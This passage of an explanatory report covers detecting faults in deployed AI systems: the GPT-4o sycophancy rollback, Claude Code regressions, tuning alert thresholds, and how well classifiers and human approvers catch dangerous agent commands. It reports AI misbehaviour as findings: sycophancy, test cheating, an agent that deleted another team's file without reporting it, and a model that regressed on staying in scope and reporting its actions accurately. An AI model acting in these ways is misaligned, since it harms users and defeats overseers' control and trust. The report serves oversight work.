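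Users complained at once. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. It began a full rollback on Monday and completed it in about 24 hours.

The rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Since March, company leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, or was revealing the mysteries of the universe. OpenAI withdrew the extreme version within days, but the milder sycophancy lasted far longer, partly because the company kept the March version for being better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor.

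During those months OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that *The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show why sycophancy mattered, but we can't tell from the count how many of the crises it caused, or which version of the model was involved in each.

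### Did OpenAI's changes work?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update before release. It also promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.

OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the most recent GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of messages and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the GPT-5 model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

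These improvements are large, but OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training GPT-5. If similar graders produced the test results, the model may have learned partly to satisfy the graders. The company published the fall in sycophancy on live traffic only as a percentage, without the starting rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often GPT-5 still flatters people. Some users were still complaining in 2026. A reporter's five informal tests, described in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, did not support their complaints, but five tests are weak evidence.

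OpenAI has since started testing its models for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. In May 2025 its research on this was not yet part of the release process. By October it had a set of test conversations, which its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists among its new safety evaluations.

Developers can also make pre-release tests more like real use by replaying past conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. An automated grader then estimated how often the new replies had various safety problems. This shows how a model would respond to real users' messages before release, without engineers needing to know who the users are. But the replayed users can't react to the new replies, so the method can miss harm that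 builds up over many turns. OpenAI also warns that traffic changes over time and that the original conditions are hard to reconstruct faithfully. It repeated the check for GPT-5.5.

The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as the company is quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says these covered whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions accurately. But it was better than its predecessor at not giving up on a task, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. In May 2025, OpenAI had used its deception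 tests mostly to track progress and seldom to stop a release.

However, the problems with Astra showed up in evaluations that already existed. No public case has tested the harder promise, which was to stop a launch when the numbers look good and only the testers are uneasy. Commercial pressure to favour usage figures also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

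### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks in spring 2026 that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The model itself had not changed, and customers who used it directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default. The company reversed the decision on 7 April.

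The second change affected how much of its earlier reasoning the model could see. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also cache their processing of the conversation, but they delete the cache after a period of inactivity, so resuming an old session means processing everything again. To reduce this work, Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the program remove it on every later turn as well, keeping only the most recent block. The agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

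The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and seen no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

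A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model normally passes 80% of tasks, detecting a fall to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks for each version. A team that runs many evaluations can also easily see such a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed similar drops, but Anthropic did not publish how many evaluations it ran or their margins of error. Withdrawing the instruction was still sensible because doing so had little downside.

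### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints

Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code showed the problems. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which automated tests are unlikely to include. Employees also often used a different version from the public one. An internal experiment and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning made the bug harder to reproduce. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software test, and finding its cause took more than a week.

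As in 2025, overlapping causes made the problem harder to diagnose. Complaints about lower effort began weeks before the reasoning bug existed, so no single cause could explain all of them. Anthropic could immediately confirm that its servers and programming interface were working properly, which narrowed the search, but that check did not cover the product built on them.

People outside the company also had evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before reading it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified. The audit also shows that it can be useful to measure an agent's steps.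 For example, the share of edits an agent makes without first reading the file is simple to calculate, and it can change well before the share of failed tasks does.

Regressions are harder to notice in automated use. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude Code notices poor quality and can correct it, while in an automated pipeline the damage may not appear until "3 tasks downstream". If companies run more of their agents unattended, there will be fewer of the complaints that exposed all three incidents.

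### Missing, noisy and overruled

The seven changes escaped detection, or survived it, for different reasons.

| Change | What failed | Check most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Complaints and evaluations too noisy at 0.8%; probably no test through live routing | Tests through the load balancer, with results split by server type |
| Corrupted output | No check for out-of-place characters | An automatic count of such characters |
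| Compiler fault | Evaluations too insensitive to an intermittent fault | Comparison with an exact calculation at many batch sizes |
| Agreeable GPT-4o | No measurement of sycophancy, and a warning overruled | A sycophancy evaluation, or a delay to follow up the testers' concern |
| Lower effort | Anthropic measured the loss but misjudged how much users would mind | A trial with a small group of users |
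| Discarded reasoning | No test of resumed sessions in the public version | A test that leaves a session idle for over an hour |
| Length limit | Evaluations too narrow | Broader evaluations with each line removed in turn |

A noisy measurement can be improved by collecting more data or splitting the data better. If a measurement is missing, collecting more data from the existing measurements doesn't help, as OpenAI's A/B test showed. When a warning was overruled, the decision process needs to change, because the people who approved the release already had the information.

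Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers overruling the testers OpenAI's biggest mistake, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they often do, giving them a veto would block many good releases. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days, without cancelling it, while somebody wrote test prompts to check what "feels off" meant. When OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a short delay to a routine update would have done little harm compared with what a bad update could do.

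User complaints exposed the faults in all three incidents, but at very different speeds. OpenAI gave everyone the same flattering model at nearly the same time, and their complaints were consistent, so it recognised the problem in two days. Anthropic's faults affected scattered groups of users and caused different symptoms. A fault that affects a small share of users can therefore last longer than one that affects everybody, even if it is just as bad for those users.

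### Which incident would each remedy have caught?

Continuous evaluation on production systems would probably have caught the routing fault near its peak. It might have missed the fault in early August, when fewer than one test request in a hundred would have gone to the wrong server. With sticky routing, a test program that keeps one session open may measure the same healthy server all day, so it should start many new sessions. Continuous evaluation would also have been more likely than tests on a quiet server to encounter the batch sizes that triggered the compiler fault. It would not have helped with GPT-4o unless OpenAI had included a test for sycophancy.

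Canary releases were already in use when Anthropic's 2025 faults got through. A canary release limits the harm from a bad change, but a team can detect the change only if it measures something the change affects. If 1% of traffic had gone to a new system that misrouted 0.8% of its requests, only one in 12,500 of all requests would have been affected. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a canary release too, and the bad version did better in it. But a canary release with a count of unexpected characters could have worked well for the corrupted output, and Anthropic has added tests for such characters to its deployment process.

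During a soak period, a change runs for a limited group before everyone gets it. Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent. A soak period could have helped with the reasoning bug, because real users leave sessions overnight and come back to them. It would have helped less with the length limit, which had already spent weeks in internal testing, because waiting longer doesn't broaden a narrow set of evaluations. For GPT-4o, a week with volunteers who wrote down what they disliked might have exposed the flattery, since users' written complaints were far more informative than their ratings.

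Anthropic found the length limit by testing each line of the instructions, so doing this earlier would have caught it. None of the other six changes was a line in a prompt. The method can also miss two lines that each make the model too brief, because removing either one leaves the other in place and both seem harmless. Anthropic said that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, and OpenAI's training changes looked beneficial until the company combined them. Teams therefore need to compare the whole new version with the whole old one, as well as testing the parts.

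For the reasoning bug, Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that its automated code reviewer would see more of the surrounding code. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the related code, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers already knew that the change was faulty. They would also need to know how many harmless changes the reviewer flags to judge whether its warnings are reliable.

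## When and how should thresholds be revised?

A threshold suits the model, users, grader and costs that the team had when it chose the value. If one of these changes, the old threshold may flag too many cases or too few, even if it was right at the time. The shop could have five sound reasons to reconsider:

| What changed | Example at the shop | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version makes far fewer wrongful promises | Raise the score that triggers a flag |
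| Users | The shop starts selling to businesses, whose contracts have different refund terms | Measure the grader's errors again before deciding |
| Grader | An update doubles its false-positive rate | Raise the threshold, or go back to the old grader |
| Costs | The shop decides to honour small mistaken promises, so a miss costs 10 units instead of 99 | Move the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Evidence from past alerts | Staff find more wrongful promises than expected just below the threshold | Lower the threshold |

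A rise in alerts does not by itself justify raising a threshold. If the assistant has got worse, the extra alerts are correct, and raising the threshold would hide the problem. A team also should not loosen a threshold to avoid missing its behaviour target or delaying a release.

### Why a new model matters

The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

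In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Suppose a company monitors its agents with a detector that catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the company's agents cheated at these rates, 1,000 runs would give these results:

| Model | Cheating runs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
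|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 7 | 1 | 50 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80 | 72 | 8 | 46 | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 186 | 167 | 19 | 41 | 80% |

If the company switched from Astra to Neon, its alerts would only double, from 57 to 118, while the cheating it missed would rise tenfold. Reviewers might even think the detector had improved, because far more of its alerts would be correct.

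The best threshold changes too. The cost rule flags a case when the probability that it is bad exceeds a fixed level, but the same evidence implies a higher probability when cheating is more common. The adjustment is simple in odds, where a probability *r* becomes *r* / (1 − *r*):

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

The base odds of cheating are 0.8/99.2 for Astra and 8/92 for Neon, about 10.8 times as high. Evidence that gave a 15% chance of cheating with Astra gives a 66% chance with Neon. If the cost rule sets the level at 15%, a company switching from Astra to Neon should lower its score threshold so that weaker evidence also triggers a flag. If it switched from Neon to Astra, evidence that used to give a 15% chance would give less than 2%, so it should raise the threshold. The company would have to check the assumption behind this, that the detector's scores are equally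 suspicious for both models' cheating.

Even an upgrade from the same developer can sharply lower a detector's precision. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. With the same detector, precision would fall from 75% to 43%, although the newer model behaves better. The test has only 25 scenarios, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the detector's precision could be anywhere from 18% to 60%. A company's own tasks will also differ from the test scenarios, so it should use public figures only as a reason to remeasure its own baseline.

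### A procedure for revision

Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the observing and alerting in production monitoring, while people still do much of the work of configuring monitors. A team therefore needs a procedure for changing thresholds. The shop could use this one:

1. Record the outcome of every alert, including the score, the threshold, the versions of the model and grader, the reviewer's verdict and anything that happened later.
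2. Read a random sample of the conversations that the grader did not flag, to estimate how many wrongful promises it misses.
3. Replay the proposed threshold on labelled past conversations that played no part in choosing it. Include every serious past incident, and check whether the new threshold would have caught it.
4. Run the new threshold silently beside the old one on live traffic, so that it records what it would have flagged but triggers nothing.
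5. Get approval from somebody who does not benefit from having fewer alerts.
6. Log the old value, the new value, the reason, and the expected effect on false alarms and misses, so that people can later check whether the prediction was right.
7. Set a review date. If the change is temporary, the old threshold should return on that date unless somebody renews the change.

Comparing two thresholds on the same score in the replay or the silent run requires labelling only the cases that score between them, because both thresholds treat all other cases the same way. Raising the shop's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would affect 208 of every 10,000 refund conversations, of which 30 contain wrongful promises. With 7,000 refund conversations a week, the change would affect 146 of them, saving staff about 12 hours of reading and letting another 21 wrongful promises through. The people approving the change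 can decide whether that is worthwhile.

Replaying old conversations is a poor test of a threshold for a new model, because those conversations reflect the old model's behaviour. A replay also cannot show what would have happened if the system had not blocked an action. The silent run solves the first problem because it uses current behaviour, but it does not solve the second.

Approval usually needs more than one kind of knowledge. *AI Monitoring*, by IHI, a non-profit that works to improve health care, describes hospitals that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. The shop's equivalents might be the head of the refund desk, someone who understands the error rates, and the engineer who runs the assistant.

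### Looking for misses

Sampling unflagged cases is the step teams are most likely to skip, because it takes hours of reading and usually turns up nothing. In the shop's 10,000 refund conversations, the grader left 9,722 unflagged, and 20 of those contain wrongful promises. A random sample of 300 unflagged conversations has a 54% chance of including none of the 20. If it includes none, the rule of three puts the share of unflagged conversations with wrongful promises below about 1%, which could still mean 97 misses. The team then couldn't rule out a sensitivity as low as 45%, although the grader's true sensitivity is 80%.

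Staff can better evaluate a lower threshold of 0.3 by reading conversations that score between 0.3 and 0.5. A sample of 200 would contain about four wrongful promises. Staff would still need to read a random sample of conversations that score below 0.3, because they would otherwise miss the wrongful promises that the grader scores too low.

Checking only flagged cases can't reveal what a monitor missed. When NIST looked for cheating in past evaluations of AI agents, people confirmed every reported case of successful cheating, but the agency warned that its tool might have missed others. UK AISI revised a similar monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. A team that revises a monitor to reduce false alarms should run the same kind of test, because such changes often add misses.

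Adjusting a monitor using only feedback on its alerts can accidentally make it less sensitive. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that compares users' messages to a coding agent with example sentences, some of which describe known mistakes. If a message closely matches a known mistake, the tool raises an alert, which the user can label right or wrong. The tool multiplies the matching example's weight by 1.1 for each correct alert and by 0.7 for each false one. One false alert cancels out about four correct ones, so an example loses weight unless about 79% of its alerts are correct. With precision of 29%, like that of the shop's grader, an example would fall from its starting weight of 1 to the minimum of 0.05 after about 13 alerts, even though the cost rule often justifies alerts that are mostly wrong.

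As a safeguard, Wang's tool replays the proposed weights on a test set and accepts them only if a score called AUC rises by more than 0.005. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. The test set has 50 cases of each kind, or 2,500 pairs, so getting 13 more pairs in the right order is enough for acceptance. One message can do that by moving past 13 of the other kind in the ranking. AUC measures how well the tool ranks cases, not whether the threshold is in the right place, so a team would also need to check the number of misses.

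### Loosening and tightening

A team should ask for stronger evidence before loosening a threshold than before tightening it, mainly because the mistakes a loose threshold causes are harder to notice. If the shop sets its threshold too low, unnecessary flags fill the review queue within days. If it sets the threshold too high, the shorter queue looks like an improvement, and the extra wrongful promises go unnoticed until customers complain. A missed error also usually does more harm than a false alarm.

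Justifying a decision to stop flagging a group of conversations takes more data than justifying a decision to start. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm for the shop. The cost rule then sets the threshold at a 1% rate of bad conversations, and showing that a group is below it takes about 300 clean conversations. Three bad conversations among 50 would be strong evidence for starting to flag a group, because three or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time if the true rate were 1%.

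Tightening a threshold also creates more flags to review, which can lead staff to miss problems. At a threshold of 0.3, the shop's grader catches 95 of the 100 wrongful promises but flags 1,085 conversations. If staff had time to read only 500 of these and read them in random order, they would find about 44 of the promises. At the higher threshold, they could read all 278 flagged conversations and would find 80. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first would avoid this loss. In an emergency, a team can tighten a threshold immediately, run the old one silently for comparison, and use the results to decide whether to keep the change.

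### How Anthropic hardened its classifier

A revision can improve overall results and still make some cases worse. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public or private.

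Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks, which Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks that it had missed before, but it missed about 2% of those that it had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The table applies the approximate fractions to 1,000 attacks:

| | Caught after | Missed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
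| Caught before | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| Missed before | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

This gives a new miss rate of 7.8%. It is slightly higher than Anthropic's 7% because the fractions are rounded and come only from the unseen attacks.

The revision would be a clear improvement if the 18 new misses had nothing in common, but if they were all of one kind, an attacker might be able to exploit that weakness repeatedly. A team can find out whether they share a pattern only by comparing the two versions case by case, since the overall miss rates would not show the new misses.

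The test on unseen attacks is good evidence that the classifier did more than memorise the examples from Apollo. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a false-positive rate for the hardened version, so part of the gain could have come from blocking more actions of every kind. The attacks were also designed to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

### Thresholds that revise themselves

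A program can adjust a threshold after every case. In 2021 the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, a method for keeping a long-run error rate near a target when the data keep changing. Its update rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the working rate at step *t*, and errₜ is 1 if the system made an error and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how quickly the system reacts.

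The shop could apply the rule to its grader, with a target of missing 20% of wrongful promises. At each step, it would set the threshold at the score below which a share αₜ of past wrongful promises fall. From the grader's earlier results, a working rate of 0.05 corresponds to a threshold of 0.3, and a rate of 0.20 to a threshold of 0.5. Each time staff confirm a wrongful promise, they record whether the grader flagged it. With γ at 0.05, a catch raises αₜ by 0.01 and a miss lowers it by 0.04:

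| Wrongful promise | αₜ | Threshold | Result | Next αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Caught | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Caught | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.52 | Missed | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.47 | Missed | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.42 | Caught | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.43 | Missed | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.38 | Caught | 0.12 |

After three misses in seven cases, the threshold has fallen from 0.50 to about 0.39, and the grader flags more conversations.

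The method comes with a guarantee that does not depend on how the model, the users or the grader change. Adding up the updates over *T* cases gives

share missed − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γ*T*), with *t* = *T*

When αₜ is zero or less, the grader flags everything and can't miss, so αₜ can never fall below −0.04. The share missed can therefore exceed the target by at most 0.24 / (0.05 × *T*). This limits the share missed to 24.8% after 100 wrongful promises and 20.5% after 1,000.

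But the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. The grader could miss every wrongful promise about furniture and still meet the target by catching nearly all the others. The method also doesn't limit false alarms. If the grader became useless, the rule would keep misses near the target by flagging most conversations.

The rule also keeps the share of wrongful promises that the grader misses steady, so the number missed can grow. With 7,000 refund conversations a week and a 1% rate of wrongful promises, a grader at the target misses about 14 of the 70 wrongful promises each week. If the assistant gets worse and the rate doubles, the grader misses about 28 a week and still meets the target.

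Finally, the rule needs data on wrongful promises that the grader misses. If staff read only flagged conversations, every wrongful promise they confirm is one the grader caught, so αₜ rises each time. After 80 such updates, αₜ would have risen from 0.20 to 1, and the grader would flag nothing. A team that uses this method must label a random sample of all conversations, and should investigate whenever αₜ moves far from its starting value.

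### Moving baselines and fixed limits

A threshold that follows recent behaviour has the same weakness as a moving control chart. Suppose the shop's alert fires when the monthly rate of wrongful promises is more than twice the previous month's. The rate starts at 0.4% and grows by 15% a month:

| Month | Wrongful promises | Moving threshold | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61% | 1.06% | 1% |
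| 6 | 0.93% | 1.61% | 1% |
| 7 | 1.06% | 1.85% | 1% |
| 12 | 2.14% | 3.72% | 1% |

The moving threshold never fires, because each month is only 15% worse than the last. After a year, the assistant makes more than five times as many wrongful promises. A fixed outer limit of 1%, the shop's behaviour target, raises the alarm in month 7. The shop can keep both by setting the alert at whichever value is lower.

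The same protection works for adaptive conformal inference. The shop could let the program lower the threshold freely but never raise it above 0.5. This limit doesn't weaken the guarantee against too many misses, because it can only make the grader stricter.

A fixed limit is useful only if whoever or whatever adjusts the threshold can't also adjust the limit. Changing the limit should need approval from someone more senior. Claude Code's "hard denies" apply this idea to single actions, and organisations can add their own. IHI recommends an outer limit for the whole tool, with thresholds that trigger a formal review of whether a hospital should keep using it.

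### Pressure to loosen

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as they become more frequent or more often wrong. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC was above the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged did not return. According to IHI, a care team that gets ten alerts a week and finds that one or two are right will quickly learn to ignore them.

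When people ignore alerts, they in effect raise the threshold, with no test, approval or record. They can also do this through their settings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores the broadest rules because they would let commands skip its classifier.

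It may be safer to loosen a threshold officially than to keep one whose alerts people ignore. Before doing so, the team should see whether it can improve the grader, combine duplicate alerts or make each alert quicker to check. If there are still more alerts than people can read, the team can raise the threshold through the usual procedure and record how many extra misses it expects.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower kind of pressure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart soon after launch in 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to erode the rubber seals in its booster rockets. When engineers found erosion after early flights, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. Each safe return made it easier to accept the next case, even when the damage was worse.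 Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers followed procedures and did not knowingly break the rules, and each decision seemed reasonable compared with the one before.

The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger's last were weak evidence of safety. By the calculation behind the rule of three, they rule out only failure rates above about 12%, at 95% confidence.

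The shop could make the same mistake with much less at stake. Suppose the rate of wrongful promises stays at 0.9% for three weeks, just above the 0.8% alert threshold, and no customers complain. The team decides that 0.9% is normal and raises the threshold to 1%. A few months later it uses the same argument to raise it to 1.2%. To prevent this, the team should compare the proposed threshold with both the original and the current one in each log entry. It should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the rate is acceptable, because complaints arrive late.

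### Rules for changes after release

Regulators have to decide which changes a company can make to an approved system without asking again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices settle this in advance with a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI functions, which the agency finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

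- a description of the planned changes and their limits
- a protocol for the data, retraining, tests and pass marks, and for delivering the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. For example, a company whose software flags possible strokes on brain scans might get permission to adjust its threshold only if sensitivity stays above 90% on a specified test set. This resembles the shop's procedure, except that an outside body approves the test and the outer limit before anyone is under pressure to loosen them. The plan doesn't cover changes the company failed to foresee.

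The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on monitoring. Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to have a post-market monitoring system and a written plan for it. The Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, covers collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 72 doesn't give providers advance permission to make particular changes. The closest equivalent to the FDA's plan is in Article 43, which covers systems that keep learning after release. A change that the provider specified at the first assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification and doesn't require a new assessment.

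The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, sets these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for European Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties start for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
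| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Providers still need a monitoring plan, but the Commission no longer has to impose a template for it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

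The starting date for Article 72 itself is less clear. The amendment postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 72 is in the ninth chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the monitoring duty as applying to some AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk and set the requirements they must meet. Until those sections apply, it is hard to see what a provider would have to monitor for, so the later dates are probably the ones that matter in practice.

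The amendment could also discourage some providers from improving their systems. Except for systems meant for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market when the main duties start is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. Moving one alert threshold probably wouldn't count, but replacing the model might. A provider could therefore keep an older model and its thresholds to avoid the cost of meeting the new requirements.

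## Does human approval keep a system within its limits?

Many teams rely on a person to catch what a model and its automatic checks get wrong. Usually this means human approval, a person's consent to one proposed output or action before it takes effect. Other ways of involving people differ in what the person sees and how much harm can happen before they can step in.

| Form | Example at the shop | Main weakness |
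|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Staff confirm every refund before the assistant promises it | Many similar requests, each with little context |
| Approving a plan | Staff agree how the assistant will work through a batch of returns | The assistant may do something the plan didn't mention |
| Reviewing a sample afterwards | Staff read 200 finished conversations a week | Some harm has already happened |
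| Holding the power to stop | An engineer can switch off refund promises at any time | Somebody has to notice the problem first |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for human oversight. A person who approves each decision is "in the loop", one who watches and handles exceptions is "on the loop", and one who sets goals and checks overall results is "over the loop".

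### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

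The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a human tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands were probably hard for both to catch.

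People also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those with long sessions may have been less careful from the start. Alert fatigue is still a plausible explanation, because *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same effect with repeated warnings.

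The study has other limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and someone protecting a real company's database might check commands more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, which is enough for a good average but not for measuring how consistent each person is. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in these sessions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that asking people to confirm every few steps isn't safe, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

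A gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these limitations to explain away easily, at least for quick decisions about single commands. Anthropic's production data point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

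### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. Anthropic thinks many users click without reading, but it also says most prompts are probably for safe commands. The approval rate doesn't show how common each is.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and another 290 are harmless but unwanted, such as edits to the wrong file. A careful reviewer and a careless one could both approve 97% of the requests. The careful reviewer refuses exactly the 300 dangerous or unwanted requests, while the careless one refuses 300 at random and will probably catch none of the dangerous ones.

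LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn't built for AI* (2026) recommends treating an approval rate above the mid-90s as a sign of rubber-stamping. This rule would wrongly flag careful reviewers. The article's sounder advice is not to count human review as a control until the team has measured how many bad cases the reviewers catch.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and give the user more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show only a raw command on a single line. Users may not be able to tell what a command such as "make clean" will do from the command alone.

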